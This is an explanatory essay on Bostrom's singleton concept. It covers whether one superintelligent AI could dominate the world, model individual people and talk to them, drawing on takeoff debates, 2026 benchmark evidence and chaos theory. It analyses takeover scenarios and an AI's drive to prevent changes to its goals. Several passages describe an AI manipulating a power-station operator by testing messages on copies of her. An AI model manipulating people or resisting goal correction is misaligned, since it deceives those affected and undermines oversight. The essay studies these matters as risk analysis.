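# The singleton: whether a single dominant superintelligence could understand individual people and would talk to them

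## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level and can keep any rival from displacing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, borrowing the set theory word for a set with one member. A world government could be a singleton, and so could an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. An AI in that position would hold power over everyone alive, but it would not necessarily understand each person as an individual or ever talk to them. Writers who picture such an AI often assume it would understand individuals, but they disagree about whether it would talk to them.

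The definition comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a philosophy journal in 2006). Bostrom writes that a singleton's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since a large state can defy it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

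Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine could be one if no other entity were powerful enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So could a human mind that was copied into a computer and enhanced until it overtook everyone else. All of these have a ruler of some kind, but the definition does not require one. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as an agency in a broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code could also create a singleton, provided it prescribed enough to steer the whole of society towards common goals. Such a code might require its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people had accepted it and could check who complied, outsiders would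 do better by joining, and the code would spread until everyone lived under it.

World government is therefore only one type of singleton. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent, whatever institutions it uses. A singleton does not have to run everything. It may contain many different independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and Bostrom warns against assuming that it would share the vices of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement.

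All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party, acting sensibly in its own interest, helps bring about a result that nobody wants and nobody can prevent alone. An argument in the appendix to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which already uses the word, shows why he thought this ability important enough to name. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than biological organisms. Some of them would spend part of their resources on things that people value but that bring no economic return, such as play. Competitors who spent nothing on such things would outcompete these "hobbyists". A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it. The protection lasts only if no independent society remains outside it, and that requires a singleton.

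### The case for and against having one

Evolution of that sort is one of four dangers that Bostrom gives in his later note as reasons to want a singleton. The second is arms races, which are costly even when they end without a war and could be fatal with weapons from future nanotechnology. The third is a race to colonise space that would use up the resources of the cosmos, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts if there is no singleton. The fourth is extreme inequality, in which one state, elite or individual gains an overwhelming technological lead and uses it against everyone else. This last argument is weaker, as Bostrom partly concedes, because whoever held the lead might form a singleton too. He answers that a singleton that already existed could have shared the benefits more fairly.

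The main argument against having a singleton is that it might be a bad one. Neighbours can outcompete or invade a bad state, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and improved surveillance or mind control might make its rule permanent. For that reason, Bostrom had already listed a stable, repressive world regime in *Existential Risks* among the outcomes that could permanently limit humanity's potential, including the case where a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. He thinks a good singleton could reduce the risk by deliberately keeping different societies alive within it, but this helps only if the singleton is good to begin with. A singleton may also add wasteful layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force against powerful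 opponents would be dangerous. Bostrom nonetheless judged it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

### From superintelligence to a singleton AI

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from social skill and wisdom to creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and perform much worse than a person at many tasks. Bostrom's example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

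Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the idea with small changes of wording. He also warns against picturing a superintelligence as a clever nerd without social sense. He argues that a system good enough at improving itself could develop whatever skills it lacked, including empathy and political acumen.

The book defines a second term, decisive strategic advantage, as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now; domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, since a dominant agent perhaps has to withstand every attack that others could mount. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses "major strategic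 advantage" for a smaller advantage that is still enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost the war would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage from a modest lead. He imagines a project that takes a year to bring its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and progress becomes much faster. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. A rival project is six months behind, so when the leader finishes, the rival is still three months from the point where its own progress would accelerate. The leader's AI is by then vastly more capable, and the leader can use it to disable the rival before it catches up.

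A leader with a decisive advantage still has to act to create a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to achieve one. It did not use its monopoly to subdue the rest of the world. It proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency in the Baruch plan of 1946, but Stalin refused.

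It is hard to say whether the advantage was really decisive, especially since the United States declined to use it. Readers argued about this in the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book. Joshua Fox thought that a completely unscrupulous United States could have dominated the world with its first few bombs. Another commenter replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The commenters also discussed Cortés and Pizarro, whose cases are similarly unclear. Each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men, but was helped by hostages, epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the thread some years later, didn't consider the allies an objection, since an AI could find human allies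 too.

In the same thread, Diego Caleiro suggested a looser definition, under which a singleton could be a specialist able only to hold back harmful evolutionary pressures. Paul Christiano replied that something so limited would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. Under Bostrom's 2005 definition, it would qualify only if it could also defend its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain.

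A singleton AI is a singleton that consists of one superintelligent AI. This excludes rule by people who control a superintelligence, though the two look similar to those being ruled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the risk that a misaligned AI takes over from the risk that the people who control a superintelligence do. Where people keep control, they are the decision-making agency, and the result is a dictatorship or an oligarchy with a very powerful tool. If that tool talks to the population, it does so on its owners' behalf, whereas a singleton AI decides for itself whether to talk to them.

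### Three separate claims

A common picture of the singleton AI combines three claims: one agent dominates the world, it can understand any person in it, and it would choose to communicate with them. Superintelligence does not guarantee the second claim, though it is easy to see why people assume it does. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans at social skill by definition, and the list of "superpowers" in Bostrom's 2014 book includes social manipulation, which draws on psychological modelling. But the best human judges of character are often wrong about people they know well, so a machine could be much better than them and still fail to predict what a particular person will say tomorrow.

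A world dictatorship could be a singleton without understanding the people it rules. With enough informers and soldiers, it could crush every conspiracy and so meet the definition, even if its officials knew nothing about most of their subjects beyond a name and a file. It could still communicate with them by sending everyone the same letter. A self-enforcing moral code could also be a singleton, but it would have no ruling mind that could understand anyone.

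An AI could also understand people without dominating the world. In a multipolar outcome, several powerful agents coexist and none dominates. Suppose these agents are superintelligent AIs of about equal strength. Each might have an excellent person model of everyone on Earth. A person model is a representation of one particular human that an AI uses to predict what that human will think, say or do. None of these AIs would be a singleton, because the others could thwart its plans. Communication requires very little understanding or dominance. A commercial chatbot answers whoever writes to it, governs nobody, and may know no more about the person than the conversation reveals.

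Finally, an AI might dominate the world and understand everyone in it, but never talk to them. Bostrom's note allows for a machine so discreet that people would hardly notice it in their daily lives. *Singleton*, by Altair, Davis and colleagues, is the entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. It raises the grimmer possibility that a singleton may not support a civilisation at all, and may obliterate it on coming to power. The singleton's dominance would then be complete, but it would have nobody to talk to.

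If Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is right, intelligence alone does not determine whether a singleton AI would talk to people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes the thesis as the claim that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals and do not determine them. A superintelligence could presumably talk with anyone it could reach, but whether it did would depend on its reasons.

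Those reasons can be instrumental or value-based. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when it serves some other goal. A value-based reason comes from what the agent cares about for its own sake, such as people's welfare or their autonomy. An AI whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi might talk to the engineers at a power station because it needs electricity, and stop once it had its own supply. An AI that cared about the engineers might talk to them even when it needed nothing from them, to warn one of them about an illness or to ask what they wanted. It might also keep quiet out of the same concern, if it expected that advice from something so powerful would leave them unable to decide anything for themselves.

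## Would one AI come to dominate, and would it act as one agent?

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no date attached, and a world government would count as a singleton just as an AI would, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think a singleton AI is improbable.

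Bostrom's first argument is historical. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend towards larger units continues, it ends with one unit at the top. This is weak support by itself, because large units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires dissolved. The trend could also level off at a few large blocs, each strong enough to refuse a merger.

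His other grounds are mostly technological. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields its security depended on. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form and last. Bostrom also expects support for a singleton to grow if problems that only a singleton can solve get worse. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and another catastrophe might push people further toward a singleton. But cryptography could make centralised control harder, and people might decide that the drawbacks of building a singleton are too great and resist it.

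Only the technological lead points to a singleton AI in particular, and the argument for it depends on how fast AI would improve.

### From a fast takeoff to one winner

A takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast one leaves everyone but the leader little time to react. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe the argument that a fast takeoff would lead to a single winner, which they call the "dominance doctrine". They find it in the writings of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others.

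The argument starts when AI systems can do most or all AI research. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace, and the AI may loosen other limits, for instance by designing better chips. Each improvement speeds up the next, so even a small lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, or missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Finally, it stops all other AI programmes by threat or force, which makes its position permanent.

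How a lead grows depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two projects both double the effective computing power of their AI every month, and one is six months ahead. The absolute gap widens, but the leader always has 64 times as much as the follower, and the follower stays six months behind. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks as the AI improves, so that, for example, the leader doubles every week while the follower still takes a month. The takeoff argument therefore depends on doubling times that keep shrinking, or on a fixed lead that is already large enough to win.

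Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that a fixed lead would be enough for one AI to dominate. To be safe from its rivals, an AI has to predict what they will do, and the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable doubles the work, 64 times the computing power lets the leader handle only six more. Takahashi concludes that a slight superiority does not bring dominance, although a temporary lead gained by luck could become permanent if the leader used it before the others caught up. However, the winner may not need to predict its rivals so fully, since an army can destroy its enemy's factories without foreseeing everything the enemy might do.

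Even if the argument works, the winner might not be an AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes people will be able to control the superintelligence they build, so it ends with a dominant state or company. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the speed of progress but expect the developers to lose control. An AI could become a singleton only if people lost control of it or deliberately handed it power.

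### Why there might be several winners, or none

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the best-known dispute about takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project could build an AI that improved its own code and very quickly left the rest of the world far behind. Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which no project produces alone. Firms copy and buy each other's improvements, so a project that kept to itself would tend to fall behind those that traded. He also compared AI with farming and industry, which both made economies grow much faster. Britain industrialised first and gained a lot, but other countries copied it and gained too.

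They disagreed mainly about whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or on a large stock of accumulated content. The AI systems built since then partly support both views. They learn from enormous quantities of human writing, as Hanson's view suggests, but a few general methods turn that writing into ability in almost every field.

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, looks for weaknesses in the case for a single winner. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human government to use it, since it would lack the confusion and internal quarrels that hold people back. Wu answers that an AI with several objectives might find that ruling the world was not the best way to serve all of them. Wu accepts that an AI project should keep its secrets better than a human organisation, because its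 subsystems have no private interests to betray it for, but notes that rivals may make the same discoveries independently. Rivals may also be working in secret, and the leader cannot disable a project it doesn't know about. Diminishing returns could also slow the leader down while the others catch up.

Wu's most important objection is that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. During such an interval, competitors who know the same science can prepare to resist, and Wu thinks that resisting usually takes less time than conquering. That isn't always true, since nobody has built a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. The threat of retaliation has restrained the nuclear powers instead, and believers in the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to remove that threat. Wu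 claims only that lasting competition between several AIs is a real possibility, and Wu's objections support that.

There may also be no single leading system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. In its example, one agent plans a financial report and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes the summary. Together they can do something that none of them can do alone. The paper's reason for expecting this is that the most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough.

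Recent prices support part of this. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performs as well as OpenAI's previous flagship at about 15% of the cost per task, so businesses evidently have good reason to avoid the most expensive model. But Sol is also a general-purpose model, and if general ability becomes this cheap, narrow specialist models lose much of their appeal.

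Tomašev and colleagues think a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly turn a loose patchwork of agents into a general intelligence, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. They suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that work as persistent "intelligence cores". If one such cluster came to control the rest, the patchwork would have led to a singleton.

### The evidence from 2026

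AI has begun to speed up AI research, as the takeoff argument predicts. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They thought AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, and they saw no clear bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

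*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the effect run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. A leader also does not always want to go faster. While METR was still at work, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

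Faster progress at one company creates a growing lead only if the others do not speed up as much, and the public models show no such lead. Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines their results on several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it launched the fifth version on 27 October, Anthropic was one point ahead of OpenAI and eight ahead of Google (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 18 November, all three had released better models and Google had halved its distance from the top (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

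| Company | Best public score, 27 October | Best public score, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

The lead changed twice in those three weeks. Google took it with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic then regained it with Claude Fable 5.2. On a test of coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58.

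Google had only recently returned to this group. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google drew level with GPT-6 Astra in September on the previous version of the index. Google had released no proprietary model above its lighter Flash class for more than seven months, and Argon scored 23 points more than the last such model. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Google's recovery shows that a company could still catch up in 2026, although few others have Google's money and computing power.

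Some evidence points the other way. On the new version of the index, which relies more on private test questions, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, or soon will be able to) is 12 points, up from 3 on the old version. The leading companies may be close to one another and still be pulling away from everyone else. They also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead may be larger than public scores show. Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its competitors don't, since it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

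The evidence so far suggests a close race between a few companies, at least one of which is speeding up. This counts only weakly against a single winner, because in Bostrom's story of the two projects, the leader is also just a few months ahead until its AI takes over the research, and it gains a decisive lead only afterwards.

### Would the winner be one agent?

An AI that dominated the world would probably run as a great many copies in many places. The copies could still form a singleton, but not if they fought each other for control.

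Wu thinks that betrayal would never happen inside an AI system, because every subsystem would share the interests of the whole. Tomašev and colleagues claim only that conflict is less likely between agents copied from the same model. Both claims depend on what the copies want. Copies that all want more digits of pi can agree on how to use a spare computer, but copies that each want to keep *themselves* running will compete for it, even though their goals are worded identically. Copies with the same goal may also disagree about how to achieve it, since they will have learned different things.

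Distance makes it harder for the copies to agree. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Takahashi gives the response time of the human brain as about 0.1 seconds, so a mind spread across the planet could in principle respond as a whole at roughly human speed. To respond faster, it would have to let local copies decide separately. Computer scientists have proved limits on how well such copies can stay consistent. When a network splits, the copies on either side can keep answering and risk contradicting each other, or they can wait until the connection returns. If even one machine may fail without warning, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the rest will ever agree.

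Takahashi notes that waiting can often prevent these problems in practice. On Earth, two copies might occasionally tell two neighbours different things during a network fault. Between stars, where a message takes years, each copy would have to govern itself.

The AI could also stop acting as one agent because its goals changed. Palladium's 2023 magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no mind or state has ever been fully unified and that a singleton could not be either. A ruler of the world would need specialised parts, as a state needs an army and intelligence agencies, and each part would develop its own practical interests even if all shared the same ultimate values. States can hold such factions together by pointing to a foreign enemy, but a singleton has none. The factions would compete for control and sometimes go to war, which would destroy any values that did not help them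 survive.

The usual reply is that an intelligent agent would protect its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. An AI that wants to compute pi can foresee that it would compute less of it if its goal changed, so it has reason to prevent the change. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and expects it of a wide range of agents, whatever their final goals.

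Palladium's essay emphasizes that an AI may fail to keep its goals even if it wants to. MIRI spent many years looking for a mathematical design for an AI that would provably keep its goals while it improved itself, and did not find one. Part of the difficulty comes from results in logic by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, which show, roughly, that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable. An AI that had to prove a successor's reasoning sound before building it therefore could not approve even one that reasoned exactly as it did.

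These theorems limit what an AI can prove, but people trust aircraft and banking software without a complete proof that they will work. A singleton AI could store its goals in many places, compare the copies, repair errors and test each successor before giving it any power. The comparison with human institutions is also weaker than the essay suggests, because copies of an AI might have no private interests comparable to an official's career and family.

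Changes in meaning would be harder to prevent. According to the essay, Americans still value liberty, but the idea's success has changed the world so much that the meaning of liberty is no longer clear. Similarly, an AI built to protect people might have to decide whether a human mind copied into a computer is a person. Two copies of the AI with identical instructions could answer differently. Goal preservation makes a unified singleton AI plausible, but it does not settle such disagreements.

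### Rivals and the people between them

Whether one AI dominates also affects how much reason an AI has to deal with people. Wu suggests that if one of several competing AIs tried to exterminate humanity, others might interfere because they expected the extinction to help their rival more than themselves. This rivalry would also give them reasons to talk to people. If two AIs of about equal strength both wanted electricity from the same power station, its operators could choose between them, so each AI would have a reason to offer better terms and to warn the operators about the other's plans.

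The operators' position would last only as long as neither AI could easily get the electricity without them. The AIs might also agree to share the power station and leave the operators out.

A singleton AI would have no rival to outbid. It might still want something from the operators, but they could not supply electricity to a rival AI instead, so it would need to offer them only enough to secure their cooperation. If Palladium's essay is right and the AI later split into factions, each faction might start making offers to the operators again.

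## Could it model any particular person, even in principle?

An AI that wanted a power station to keep running would bargain better if it knew what each operator would accept. To know that, it would need a person model of each operator, which could capture very little about them or a great deal. People who claim that a superintelligence could model anybody may mean any of at least four grades of model.

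| Grade | What the AI can do | Example: one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical type | Predict from the groups she belongs to | Engineers of her age and pay usually refuse bribes |
| Choice model | Estimate how likely she is to make each choice open to her | She would probably refuse money, but agree if a hospital needed the power |
| Exact model | Foresee in detail what she will do and say over a long time | Next Thursday at 9.14 she will say these words and hang up |
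| Emulation | Reproduce the workings of her brain | A running copy of her answers questions |

A higher grade of model does not always predict a person more accurately. A statistical type is enough to predict, almost without fail, that the operator will sleep at some point in the next three days. An emulation could resemble her closely and still predict her actions poorly. Suppose the AI copies her brain into a computer on Monday and gives the copy an ordinary working week. By Friday the copy may have the same temper and tell the same jokes, but have accepted a job that she turned down. Whether the two would diverge like this depends on how strongly a brain amplifies small disturbances.

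### The case for feasibility

The brain is a physical system, so good enough technology should be able to measure it and predict what it will do. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, grants this to people who hope to upload their minds to computers, although he then looks for a reason it might be wrong. He thinks they hold the conservative view of physics, and that anyone who denies uploading could ever work has to name a physical obstacle rather than just call the idea weird.

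Nobody knows how much computing it would take to emulate a person's brain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The low estimates come from treating neurons or synapses as simple units, and the highest comes from simulating the random motion of molecules. In an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, most of the experts expected something between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Even at 10¹⁸, emulating all eight billion people at once would take about 10²⁸ operations per second. By 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like even the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. AI Impacts attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

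A choice model needs none of this. People leave behind messages, purchases, photographs and records of their movements, and language models can already use these to predict some of a person's answers. A singleton AI could collect far more, since nobody could stop it. It could also run experiments, such as making the operator a small offer to see how she reacted.

People are more predictable than they feel. Aaronson wrote a program that tried to guess the next key as a user pressed G and H in any order. It only checked which key had usually followed the last few presses, but it was right about 70% of the time. He compares this with a brain-scanning experiment that predicted which of two buttons a person would press at least four seconds in advance, with about 60% accuracy. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the experimenters had spaced out the presses to make earlier ones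 less useful for predicting later ones, but the program did well without any information about the brain.

A choice model would be enough for most purposes. Suppose the AI needs at least one of ten operators to agree to keep the power on, and knows only that each will agree with probability 0.7. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The AI doesn't need to know which of them will agree or what they will say. It would need a better model if it had only one attempt and the outcome depended on one person, such as a lone saboteur about to act.

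### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. A singleton AI would have a harder task, because it would be part of the universe it was trying to predict. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers use the term "embedded predictability" for what a predictor inside the universe can foresee. Such a predictor has to learn about the world by measuring it, and every measurement has some error.

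Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts some predictions out of reach of any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring its starting state grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless, even if the predictor has exactly the right laws and unlimited computing power.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball rolling without friction between three round posts. Each post has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two posts is 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. Because the post is curved, the angle of the surface where the ball strikes is off by at least *d*/R. The bounce doubles that difference, just as turning a mirror turns the reflected beam by twice as much. The ball then travels at least L before it hits another post, so by then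 its path is off by at least 2L/R times *d*. Here 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to only 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces. After twelve, it is 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a post, so the ball may miss a post it was forecast to hit in the middle.

Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, since nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is slightly too strict, because a real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics allows errors more than a million times smaller for an object that heavy. But reducing the error by a factor of a million would add fewer than nine bounces to the forecast, because each bounce multiplies the error by five. When errors grow exponentially, even enormous improvements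 in measurement extend the forecast only slightly.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which relies largely on a 2003 review by the neuroscientists Henri Korn and Philippe Faure, describes chaos at many scales in the nervous system. Single neurons can fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically. In one small network of neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The human retina's response to a flashing light becomes chaotic in stages as the flashes speed up. Below 9 flashes per second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeats every two flashes, and above 12, every four. Above 15, the response does not repeat, and people describe the light as flickering.

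Chaos in nerve tissue does not always make an animal harder to predict. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular rhythm that differs for each smell.

The clearest evidence of chaos in the whole brain comes from epilepsy. Scalp electrodes show unmistakable chaos during a seizure, with uncertainty about the brain's state doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. Some recordings look chaotic, but certain kinds of noise produce similar patterns. AI Impacts points out that either chaos or noise would make the brain hard to predict.

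AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. That seems too short, even if errors grow as fast as they do in measurements of seizures. An initial error of one part in a million would then take about 20 doublings, or six to ten seconds, to become as large as the whole range of possible states. Modeling someone's whole week exactly would still be hopeless at that rate. However, people aren't deciding anything during a seizure, and nobody has measured a comparable rate in someone deciding whether to take a job. A person's decisions may also be predictable even when the exact state of their neurons is not. At nine tomorrow morning, the operator's brain could be in any of a vast number of states, and in nearly all of them she will be at work and speaking her native language.

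According to the 2023 investigation, much of human behaviour is still predictable, and it draws a comparison with the weather. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than the average weather for that place and date. Similarly, good rules of thumb about the operator might predict what she will do next month better than a simulation of her neurons would. Chaos would then rule out an exact model of her, but the AI could still have a good model of her choices.

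Even the odds can change, since in some chaotic systems the long-run averages shift unpredictably. The operator might miss her train, sit next to a stranger on the next one, marry him and move abroad. The AI's figures about her old habits would then be of little use, so it would have to keep watching her and revising its model.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos would make people harder to manipulate. An AI with an emulation of the operator could try thousands of messages on the copy and send her the one that worked best, but this fails if the copy does not respond as she would. The AI might not need a faithful copy, though. It could try each message on a hundred rough copies and choose the one that persuaded most of them, much as an advertiser tests a slogan on a sample of customers. Chaos does not rule out predicting her choice with good odds in this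 way.

Critics of the argument from chaos also say that if planning required predicting chaotic systems, people could not plan either. Yet people build roofs without knowing which days it will rain. To show that chaos would hinder a superintelligence, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory does not imply that.

Heninger's own description of expert pinball supports the critics. Professionals rarely let the ball rattle between the posts. They catch it on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits their skill, because they have to avoid part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* answered that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool would enter a situation that demanded genius if he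 could avoid it. By the same reasoning, an AI that could not predict the operator in a crisis might still be able to prevent the crisis.

Chaotic systems can also be easier to steer than to predict, since a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, swings chaotically if left alone, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright. According to AI Impacts, this kind of steering requires corrections that come faster than the errors grow and that act on whatever the chaos amplifies. If chaos in the brain amplifies disturbances as small as those of single atoms, completely controlling a person would require adjusting atoms inside her head. If the small disturbances average out at some intermediate scale, such as that of neurons, the important ones come from outside, and an AI could supply those by talking to her.

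An AI would rarely want complete control of a person. It might only want its operator to stay willing to keep the power on, and it could check this in conversation and respond to each doubt as she raised it. Its influence would weaken if she spent a month without a phone. She would also have her own aims, and friends who talked to her. People correct for disturbances in pursuing their aims, as when someone gets to work on time despite a cancelled train. This makes them easier to predict but harder to push off course.

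### Could quantum physics make a person uncopyable?

Aaronson looks for an obstacle that no future scanner could get around, and finds a candidate in the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1, written *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where *a* and *b* determine how likely each result is when someone measures it. A machine that could copy every possible state would have to turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because quantum mechanics is linear, it would then turn the combination into *a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩. But two copies of the combination would be (*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) multiplied by itself, which also contains the terms 01 and 10, so no such machine can exist. Measuring the qubit does not help, since a measurement gives a single result and destroys the rest of the information.

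This would matter for people only if their decisions depended on such states. Aaronson does not believe the brain is a quantum computer. He thinks it stores and processes information classically, which a scanner could in principle read. But he thinks it possible that a single photon could disturb a few molecules near an ion channel, one of the gates that determine when a neuron fires, and that the effect could spread from neuron to neuron until it changed a decision.

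Aaronson is looking for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can even agree on the odds. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds exactly, and an AI that knew the exact odds of everything the operator might do would have a perfect choice model. Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", may have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, and that nobody knows their precise state. If freebits influence decisions, no technology could calculate even the odds of some things people do.

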